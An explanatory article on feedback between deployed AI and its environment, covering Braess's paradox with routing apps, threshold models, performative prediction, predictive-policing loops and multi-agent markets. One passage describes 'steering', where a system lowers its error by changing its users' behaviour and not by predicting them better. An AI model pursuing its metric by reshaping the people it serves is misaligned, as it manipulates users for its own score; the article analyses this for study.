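# How deploying advanced AI shifts economic and social equilibria, and how those shifts act back on AI

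## Equilibria, feedback loops and what a deployed system changes

The equilibrium effects of AI are the ways people, firms, institutions and other software change their behaviour in response to an AI system in use. A tool that screens job applications changes how applicants write them, and a pricing program changes what rival sellers charge. Some of these changes fade, but others settle into a new pattern that the next version of the system has to work within and that supplies its data, customers and funding. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Their predictions can influence what houses sell for, and those sales then feed the next predictions. Testing such an algorithm on sales from before its release therefore measures its accuracy in a market it has not yet influenced.

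Economists, sociologists and traffic engineers studied adjustments of this kind long before machine learning, and most of the concepts come from them.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the choice that serves one party best, given what everyone else is doing. When every party is making a best response, nobody gains by changing only their own choice, so the pattern persists. Economists call this pattern an equilibrium, or more exactly a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

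Many situations have several equilibria. A country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either habit sustains itself once it exists. An equilibrium shift is a move from one self-sustaining pattern to another, such as Sweden's change from left to right in 1967. Sweden needed a law and a fixed date because no single driver could start the change. A new technology can cause a shift without coordination by adding an option that makes the old pattern unstable.

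Bad equilibria result mostly from externalities, the harms or benefits of a decision to people other than the one making it. For example, a driver who joins a busy road considers their own delay but not the small delay they add for everybody behind them.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey take longer. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012), illustrates this with 4,000 cars. The same thing happens in their example if the road was always there and a navigation app reveals it to drivers.

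Each morning 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes (cars/100) minutes, and ends with a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, because if one route were faster, some would switch to it until the times matched. Each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

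Now an app shows everyone a lane that joins the midpoints of the two routes and takes almost no time to drive. A driver can take the first narrow road, cross over, and finish on the second narrow road. The first person to try it needs about 40 minutes. Others follow, because a narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road takes 45. Once everyone has switched, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which adds 15 minutes a day for every driver. No driver can recover that time alone, because going back to either old route would take 85 minutes.

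The externality grows as the lane fills. The first driver to use it saves 25 minutes and adds a combined total of about 20 minutes to the trips of the 2,000 drivers already on the second narrow road, which is a net gain. The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes but delays the others by a combined total of about 40, which is a net loss.

What happens when only some drivers have the app? Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, define an equilibrium for drivers who know different sets of roads, in which each group uses the fastest routes it knows of. Applied to the 4,000 drivers, their definition gives these times in minutes:

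| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

A driver without the app always gains by installing it, however many others already use it. Yet the average trip is shortest with 500 users, and beyond 2,500 even the users are worse off than before the app existed. A trial with a few hundred drivers would therefore show a clear benefit but not the harm that comes with wider adoption.

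Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which road networks are safe from this effect. These networks consist of pieces joined end to end, where every route through a piece includes at least one road that no other route through that piece uses. In any other network, some combination of travel times makes better-informed drivers slower. They expect few real networks to qualify, but their theorem doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

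### What researchers have measured on real roads

Real-world evidence for the paradox comes mainly from road closures. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) lists New York, Boston and Seoul as places where people have observed it. Traffic in Seoul did speed up after the city removed an expressway, though the removal was part of a larger redevelopment. The well-known Boston result is a calculation about which streets the city could close.

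The most detailed work on navigation apps uses simulation. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) fed real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome. It raised the share of drivers following the advice from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. At full adoption in heavy traffic, cars used up to 14% fewer distinct stretches of road than when nobody followed the advice. Emissions often followed the same curve as the average trip in the table above. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest at 20% adoption, and at full adoption they were 9% higher than with no app. But in Milan, several services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption because they moved traffic onto large roads with spare capacity. Live routing might do better, since the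 study used routes based on typical traffic and the simulated apps could not steer drivers around jams the apps had caused.

Routing apps might also move congestion elsewhere. In a simulation of Pasadena, California, travel times on the freeway and on nearby city streets evened out once about 17% of drivers used the apps (*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, 2017). Part of the freeway's traffic had moved onto streets with traffic lights and stop signs, which weren't built to carry it.

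The best field evidence comes from a six-month Google experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternating days, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested stretches of road per city, towards alternatives of similar length. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads that the rerouting affected. These gains show that ordinary routing, which serves each driver separately, makes traffic slightly slower than it could be. Because the experiment compares two kinds of app routing, it can't show whether cities would be better off without apps.

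### Loops and tipping points

Traffic on parallel roads normally corrects itself, because drivers leave a road when it fills and slows down, which lets it speed up again. This is a balancing loop, a chain of effects in which a change ends up reducing itself. Balancing loops can overshoot. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows mathematically that when most drivers follow live routing, traffic can swing back and forth between highways without settling. The paper proposes limiting how quickly travellers react.

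In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change. For example, a rumour of a shortage brings shoppers to the store, and the emptier shelves bring more shoppers. Reinforcing loops explain why small causes sometimes have very large effects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the classic model of this.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe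 the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share taking part at time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Participation stops changing when F(r) = r, and there may be several such equilibria. The second crowd has two, at one rioter and at 100. If a second person joins by accident, the two people with threshold 2 follow, and then so does everyone else. Two rioters is that crowd's tipping point, the level beyond which a small further change moves the system to another equilibrium.

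Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* with people who sometimes act too early or too late. The added randomness made crowds easier to predict, because someone usually acted by chance where a gap in thresholds would otherwise have stopped the spread. Granovetter's knife-edge result therefore overstates how much one person affects the outcome. His broader warning that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes" holds up better. He meant the model to cover strikes, migration and the spread of new technologies as well as riots. It applies readily to a profession in which each firm adopts an AI tool once enough competitors have.

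### Three levels of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels at which such loops bear on the design of an AI system. The paper is about reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score, but the distinction applies to any system that its makers update after release. A thermostat illustrates all three levels.

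In **control feedback**, a system acts on what it senses, following a rule that stays the same. When a room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace, then turns it off once the room has warmed.

**Behavioural feedback** changes the rule. A smart thermostat records how well it has held the temperature and adjusts how early it starts the furnace.

**Exogenous feedback**, or exo-feedback, changes the world around the system. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that smart thermostats could change what people expect of a comfortable home, as well as the demand for electricity across buildings, towns and regions. Suppose that thousands of thermostats in a city learn to start heating at five in the afternoon, before people come home. The power company sees a new peak in demand and raises its price for that hour. Households change their settings, builders choose different heating, and the thermostats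 now have to learn about homes and prices they helped to shape, although no single home's sensors can detect the cause of these changes.

Calling the new electricity price exogenous can mislead. Economists call something exogenous when it is fixed from outside the system, and endogenous when the system's own actions help produce it. By that usage, the price is endogenous to the thermostats as a group. It is exogenous only to the designer's specification, which assumes the thermostats don't affect it.

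Exo-feedback differs in the same way from distribution shift, the usual machine learning term for a change in the data that a model meets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) points out that distribution shift describes the change but not its cause. The paper cites suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, which filled up because routing algorithms recommended a shortcut that could not carry the traffic. A designer could in principle bring such effects inside the system by having it observe more and plan further ahead. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for most such effects and regard some exo-feedback as unavoidable.

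### Older forms of the idea

Social scientists had noticed long before that a statement about society can change the society it describes. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. In the terms used above, the bank has two equilibria, and the rumour pushes it past the tipping point between them.

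Merton also recognised the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself. This raised the worry that no one could publish a correct forecast of human behaviour, because people would read it and react. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast is possible under fairly mild conditions. Let f(p) be the price that results when a forecaster announces the price p. If f is continuous and both prices stay within the same finite range, then at least one p satisfies f(p) = p, a condition with the same form as Granovetter's F(r) = r. A forecast of that p comes true after everyone has reacted to it. The proof does not show how to find p, and the outcome may not be a good one.

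A later experiment with AI agents produced a self-defeating forecast. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on one GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads. If they split evenly, trips would take 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that many drivers were likely to see the message and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, so the split was not an equilibrium, yet it lasted all 100 rounds. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without getting stuck, and groups of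 human players given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. Equilibrium analysis assumes that someone will take an obvious gain, but in a population of near-identical agents, there may be no one who does.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues list Goodhart's law as the characteristic risk of exo-feedback.

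Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why the breakdown should be expected. The economic models of the time estimated fixed numbers from past data, such as how much unemployment falls when inflation rises, and governments used those numbers to compare policies. Lucas objected that the numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. In his notation, the parameters θ depend on the policy λ, so they should be written θ(λ). A government that changes λ but keeps the old θ is assuming that people will decide as they did under the old policy. If it tries to lower unemployment with steady inflation, for instance, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and write it into wages and prices, and the old trade-off disappears.

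Deploying a trained model is a change of policy in Lucas's sense, because the people in its training data had not yet adjusted to it. Machine-learning researchers now study this as performative prediction, where predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict.

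## When a model changes the data it learns from

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) showed that ordinary machine-learning practice sometimes leads to the kind of correct public forecast that Grunberg and Modigliani proved possible. When data change, companies usually retrain the model on fresh data and release the new version. The researchers worked out when repeating this process converges, and what it converges to.

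In its opening example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on its customers' records, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

### Stable and optimal models

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Performative prediction replaces that source with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the data that result once people are living with model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

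PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. The two are the same model when predictions don't affect the data, but they can differ when predictions do.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that to check stability, a developer only has to refit the model on current data and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform if it were released.

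The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. In practice, people take time to react, and they remember how earlier systems treated them.

### Retraining a model with one parameter

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a cooking video, and it displays videos more prominently when it predicts longer viewing. The model has a single parameter θ, its prediction in minutes. Average watch time turns out to be 10 + εθ. The 10 minutes reflect the quality of the videos, and ε is the extra watch time that each predicted minute brings about. (Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, with 1 in place of 10, in one of their proofs.)

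If the loss is the squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the data, so each round of retraining sets θ to 10 plus ε times its old value. With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions are 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. When the prediction is 20, the average watch time is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the prediction is correct and retraining doesn't change it.

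With ε = 1.2, the predictions run 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. This is a reinforcing loop, because each round the platform finds that its prediction was too low, and correcting the error raises watch time by more than the correction. On a real platform, the growth would slow as viewers ran out of time, so ε would not stay constant.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

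- The loss is γ-strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so each dataset has one best model and the loss rises quickly on either side of it.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope changes gradually, by at most β when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. The measure of this shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one dataset into the other.

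If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two models that are one unit apart. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best fits to the two datasets are at most εβ/γ apart. When that ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the same model from any starting point.

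For squared error, β equals γ, so the limit in the video example is ε = 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance to the stable prediction halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5, and shrinks more than a hundredfold in seven rounds. With ε = 0.95, a hundredfold reduction takes 90 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. At ε = 1, the video example has no stable prediction, and θ rises by 10 every round. At ε = 1.2, a stable prediction exists at −50 minutes, but retraining moves away from it. Strong convexity matters even when feedback is very weak. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model always lies at one end of the allowed range, and a slight shift in the data can make retraining jump between the two ends forever.

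Neural networks violate the first condition because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. Common losses are strongly convex in the predictions, which is enough to prove a similar theorem. But the data must respond less strongly to the model than in the original theorem, and no kind of case can disappear from the data entirely.

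### A stable model can be a poor one

A model can converge without becoming accurate. Suppose ε is 0.5 again, but prominent videos also reach a more mixed audience. Some people watch to the end and others leave at once, so the variance of watch time is 0.25θ². The average is still 10 + 0.5θ, so retraining takes the same path as before.

| Prediction θ | Average watch time after release | Variance | Expected squared error | Next prediction |
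|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The performative risk is (10 − 0.5θ)² + 0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 10, where it equals 50. Retraining reaches this optimal model but doesn't stop there, because on the data that θ = 10 produces, a prediction of 15 would have an error of only 25. Releasing 15 changes the data again, and the error rises to 62.5. Retraining converges to 20, where the error is 100, the highest for any prediction between 0 and 20. All three conditions of the theorem still hold, because the sensitivity in this version is at most about 0.71.

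A developer using the stable model would have trouble noticing the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. On the data collected at θ = 20, a prediction of 10 has an error of 200, twice that of the model in use. Its error would fall to 50 only after its release changed the data.

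Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. If φ is the model now in use, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Lowering the error on current data is called learning, and moving the data somewhere easier to predict is called steering. For φ = 20 and θ = 10, the sum is 200 − 150 = 50, so the whole improvement comes from steering. A system that accounts for its own effect on the data may therefore gain by changing its users as well as by understanding them.

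Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound tightens as feedback weakens. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any available model. In their example, ε is more than half of γ/β but still below γ/β, so the convergence theorem guarantees that retraining will arrive at this model.

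In the video example, a platform that recorded the error after each release would have seen it fall from 100 to 50 and then rise, and could have gone back to θ = 10.

### People who adapt to the rule

The distribution map can describe any response, including a deliberate one. In strategic classification, people learn what a model rewards and change their data to suit it. A loan applicant might close a credit card because the bank's model penalises open credit lines. In the usual formulation, each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the effort and expense of changing, then picks the best response. The performatively optimal model is the one a bank would choose if it correctly anticipated all these responses before releasing a model.

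Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit records from 18,357 people. Applicants in the simulation could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and ε measured how easily they could do so. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when it was large. The theorem guaranteed convergence only at ε = 0.01, but retraining also settled at other small values, so the theorem's condition was stricter than necessary here. The simulation tests the mathematics rather than how borrowers behave, because the researchers chose how applicants responded and assumed that gaming the score never changed whether someone repaid.

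How much a model can change people also depends on who runs it. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing different predictions. In the video example with ε = 0.5, raising the prediction by 10 minutes adds 5 minutes of watch time. A small website whose visitors could easily leave would have much less effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose using the measure as evidence in antitrust investigations, where it could show a firm's influence over its users even when the firm charges them nothing.

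### Police patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing was one of the first applications in which researchers analysed such a loop mathematically. The software uses records of past crime to recommend where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find, and those records inform the next recommendations. Unlike the loops at the bank and the video platform, this one can arise even if nobody changes their behaviour, because crime records can change while crime stays the same.

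*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with two districts and one officer. An urn contains red balls for records from district A and black balls for records from district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

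When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols sent to each settles at a random level, not reliably at half. That level depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from almost all patrols in A to almost all in B.

When the rates differ, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, even if the rates are 10% and 11% and a proportional split would send only 52% of patrols there. Each visit to the 11% district adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to the other, and those balls lead to more visits. But the theorem only describes the split after unlimited time. If both districts start with one ball and the urn follows its average course, the 11% district reaches 90% of patrols only after tens of billions of records. With such similar districts, a town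 is far more likely to get stuck with a split that reflects old records and chance.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where officers patrol, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues estimated drug use in two Oakland districts and found that splitting patrols in proportion to it would send 56.7% to the district with more drug use. Their formula sends about 60% there if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight.

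Their correction discards some of the records that patrols produce. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the department drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If a and b are the two districts' shares of patrols, and λ(A) and λ(B) are their crime rates, the chance of adding a record from A is a × λ(A) × b, and from B it is b × λ(B) × a. Both products contain a × b, so new records arrive in proportion to each district's crime rate. The department can do this without changing the software, because the correction affects only its input data.

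The researchers tested the correction in simulations that started with Oakland's historical records and generated new crimes from the drug-use estimates. In 1,000 runs of the urn over 1,000 days, using only discovered crimes, patrols converged on a single district. They converged much faster than in the 10% and 11% example because the rates were further apart and the urn gradually discarded old records. With the correction, patrols approached the right split. The researchers also simulated PredPol, commercial software that the Los Angeles police used, for one year at a time. Its recommendations varied widely between runs and missed the right split. The correction kept them near it, though they were still very noisy.

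Oakland's records contained 609 incidents for one district and 7 for another, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. That gap suggests the records were a poor guide to where people used drugs, but it doesn't show that software caused the gap. The paper simulated patrols rather than following a real department's over time. The simulation assumed that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, and that patrols don't deter any. Deterrence would add a balancing loop, since heavily patrolled districts would have fewer crimes to record.

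### Stability without the old conditions

The requirement that data respond gradually is often unrealistic, because many institutions act when a score crosses a threshold. A school might offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can decide whether a student gets help. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin as a real case where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

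When outcomes change abruptly in response to predictions, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each one is as wrong as possible. Even when a stable model exists, strong feedback can make finding one so hard that computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in general.

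Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Any no-regret algorithm generates such a mixture. These algorithms update after every round, and over time their average loss comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Many standard methods qualify, including common forms of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. However, the guarantees apply to convex losses, which are simpler than those of neural networks.

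The proof is short because the comparison it needs is already in the definition of regret. Regret is each model's loss on the data that followed its release, minus the loss that one fixed alternative would have had on the same data. Averaged over many rounds, this difference goes to zero or below. Random sampling adds noise, which also averages out. No step in the proof depends on how people respond to the models.

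In the 0-or-1 example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one fixes the problem. The predictions are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, converging to 0.5, which is also the optimal prediction.

A stable model can still predict poorly. In the video example with ε = 1.2 and predictions capped at 60 minutes, retraining on all past data raises the prediction to 60 and keeps it there, because the average watch time is then 82 minutes and 60 is the closest allowed prediction. The model is stable, yet no allowed prediction has a larger error. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst available, and leave open when they are good. Random choice also has a drawback, since two identical students may receive different predictions.

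Another difficulty is that an institution has to release many models before the mixture becomes stable. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of releases to roughly d × log(1/α), where d is the number of parameters and α is the remaining error. Earlier methods needed a number that grows as a power of 1/α. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. If the original conditions hold, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture produces a single stable model. The number of releases grows with d, so the method could suit a credit score with a few dozen parameters but could hardly suit a neural network with billions.

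### What survives strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have two parts, one that depends on the model's predictions and one that does not. He calls the independent part the stable signal. In the video example, it is the 10 minutes that reflect quality. Hardt asks whether retraining can recover this signal under strong feedback, when the model's influence is larger.

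Retraining alone doesn't always converge, as the runaway case with ε = 1.2 showed. Hardt adds regularisation, a common technique for stopping models from fitting noise. The penalty here is δ times the squared prediction. Each round then sets the new prediction to (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ), which converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than ε. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions start 0, 5, 8, 9.8 and converge to 12.5.

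The prediction of 12.5 minutes is far too low, because it leads to an average watch time of 25 minutes. But the platform would still rank the better videos first, because the prediction for a weaker type of video with a stable signal of 5 minutes would settle at 6.25, half as much. Two rounds of retraining are also enough to calculate ε, and from it the stable model without the penalty. In the earlier sequence of 0, 10 and 15, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so ε = 0.5 and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

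Hardt's second method is to rescale the predictions after each round of retraining so that their overall size stays the same. In his example, clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Rescaled retraining still converges to the quality ranking, but the remaining error, measured as an angle, shrinks by only about a tenth per round.

This result depends on the model affecting every item equally. Suppose one type of video has a signal of 10 and feedback of 0.2, while another has a signal of 8 and feedback of 1. With δ = 1, the first settles at 5.6 and the second at 8, so the videos with the weaker signal rank higher. Hardt's equations allow for such differences and still converge, but the ranking may no longer be correct. The theory also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. The police urn violates this requirement when it counts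 only discovered crimes, because a district without patrols disappears from the records.

The same reasoning applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. The stable signal is the real data, and the feedback is the generated text. If each new training set contains a fixed share of real data, the gap between the model and the real data shrinks by that share every round. With 10% real data, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the share declines slowly, such as 1/t in round t, but not if it declines as fast as 1/t².

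Developers often keep old training data and add to it, which greatly slows convergence. If 10% of each addition is real data, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

These results are theorems, and Hardt did not train any language models to test them. They assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Under those assumptions, a model that trains only on its own output doesn't change, whereas real models trained this way can lose rare words and facts. The theorems therefore explain why a small amount of real data can have a large effect, but they don't determine how much a particular model needs.

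## Modelling many parties that adapt to one another

Performative prediction describes one model and a population that reacts to it. In a market, the people and firms that react also compete with each other, and many of them have their own AI systems. Each one's best choice then depends on what the others choose.

Suppose thousands of similar sellers each earn $90 a day, and a software firm offers them an AI sales agent for $60 a day. Customers are twice as likely to pick a seller with an agent as one without, but their total spending stays the same. What happens when half the sellers adopt it?

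### From one decision-maker to many

A developer would usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, the standard description of one party making a series of decisions. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states, such as the seller's stock and the prices on offer.
- A is the set of actions, such as the prices the seller could set.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule, which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.
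- R(s, a) is the reward, here the seller's profit.
- γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π chooses an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. P and R stay the same whichever policy the developer deploys.

A Markov game has several parties, each with its own actions and rewards. The next state depends on everyone's actions, so the transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Party i's expected return depends on everyone's policy:

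J_i(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[Σ γᵗ R_i(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ lists all the actions taken at time t

If rivals never changed their policies, a seller could average over their behaviour and treat the market as a decision process with a fixed rule. Once rivals respond to the seller's agent, that average changes, even though the rules of the market stay the same.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term endogenous non-stationarity for cases where deploying a policy π changes the transition rule or the reward because other parties respond, so that P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a). A seasonal rise in demand doesn't count, because the policy didn't cause it.

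They call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the policy's expected return under the historical rule P, and J_deploy is its expected return under P_π, the rule after others have responded. In the example, when a share s of sellers have agents, a seller without one earns 90/(1 + s) dollars a day, and a seller with one earns 180/(1 + s) − 60.

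| Sellers with agents | Daily profit with an agent | Daily profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $120 | $90 |
| 25% | $84 | $72 |
| 50% | $60 | $60 |
| 75% | $43 | $51 |
| Almost all | $30 | $45 |

A trial with one seller would show a profit of $120 a day, but the profit falls to $60 when half the sellers have agents.

A better agent can widen the gap and lower the final profit. If an agent made sellers 2.5 times as likely to be picked, the trial would show $165. But about 83% of sellers would then adopt it, and each would end up with $40. Trivedi and colleagues call an agent self-undermining when changes that improve its training performance reduce its performance after deployment. Their proof assumes that rivals respond strongly and in ways that hurt the agent's owner, as they do here.

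### Four ways to model the response

Researchers use four main families of model to work out how such responses develop.

| Family | What goes in | What the model computes | What comes out | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium models | Each party's options and payoffs | A pattern in which nobody gains by changing alone | Adoption, prices and profits after everyone adjusts | Laboratory experiments and market data |
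| Agent-based simulation | Rules for many individuals, and who meets whom | Everyone's decisions, step by step, over many runs | A range of possible paths | Comparison with real patterns or records |
| System dynamics | Totals, flows between them and delays | How the totals change over time | One path for each scenario | Fit to past statistics |
| Populations of language-model agents | Roles, goals and rules in ordinary language | The choices the language model makes in each role | Conversations, deals and prices | Human experiments and real transactions |

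### Equilibrium models

Setting the two profits equal gives the game-theoretic equilibrium, s = 1/2, where half the sellers adopt the agent. Every seller then earns $30 less than before the agent existed, but none can gain by adopting or dropping it. The lost money goes to the software firm, because half the sellers pay it $60 each.

A general-equilibrium model would track that money through the rest of the economy. The software firm pays wages and dividends, the sellers' former staff have less to spend, and prices in other markets adjust. Solving the model means finding prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Economists have used equilibrium models to study pricing algorithms and the effect of automation on consumer demand.

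Economists can check such predictions by building a small market in a laboratory. In 1962 Vernon Smith gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. They traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out offers, as on a stock exchange. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades. Smith's traders didn't know this, yet their average price moved from $1.80 to $2.03 over five rounds, and the typical distance of prices from $2.00 shrank from 11.8% to 3.5%. Equilibrium models often work well for markets with simple goods and repeated trading, like this one. The experiment is weaker evidence about a new technology that people use only once or twice before conditions change.

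### Agent-based simulation

An agent-based simulation gives each seller its own characteristics and rules. One seller might copy the most successful of five acquaintances, while another waits until a contract expires. A program simulates the market day by day, and the whole simulation is usually repeated many times because chance affects who meets whom. The results can show how long adoption takes, which sellers fail along the way, and how often the market ends up far from half.

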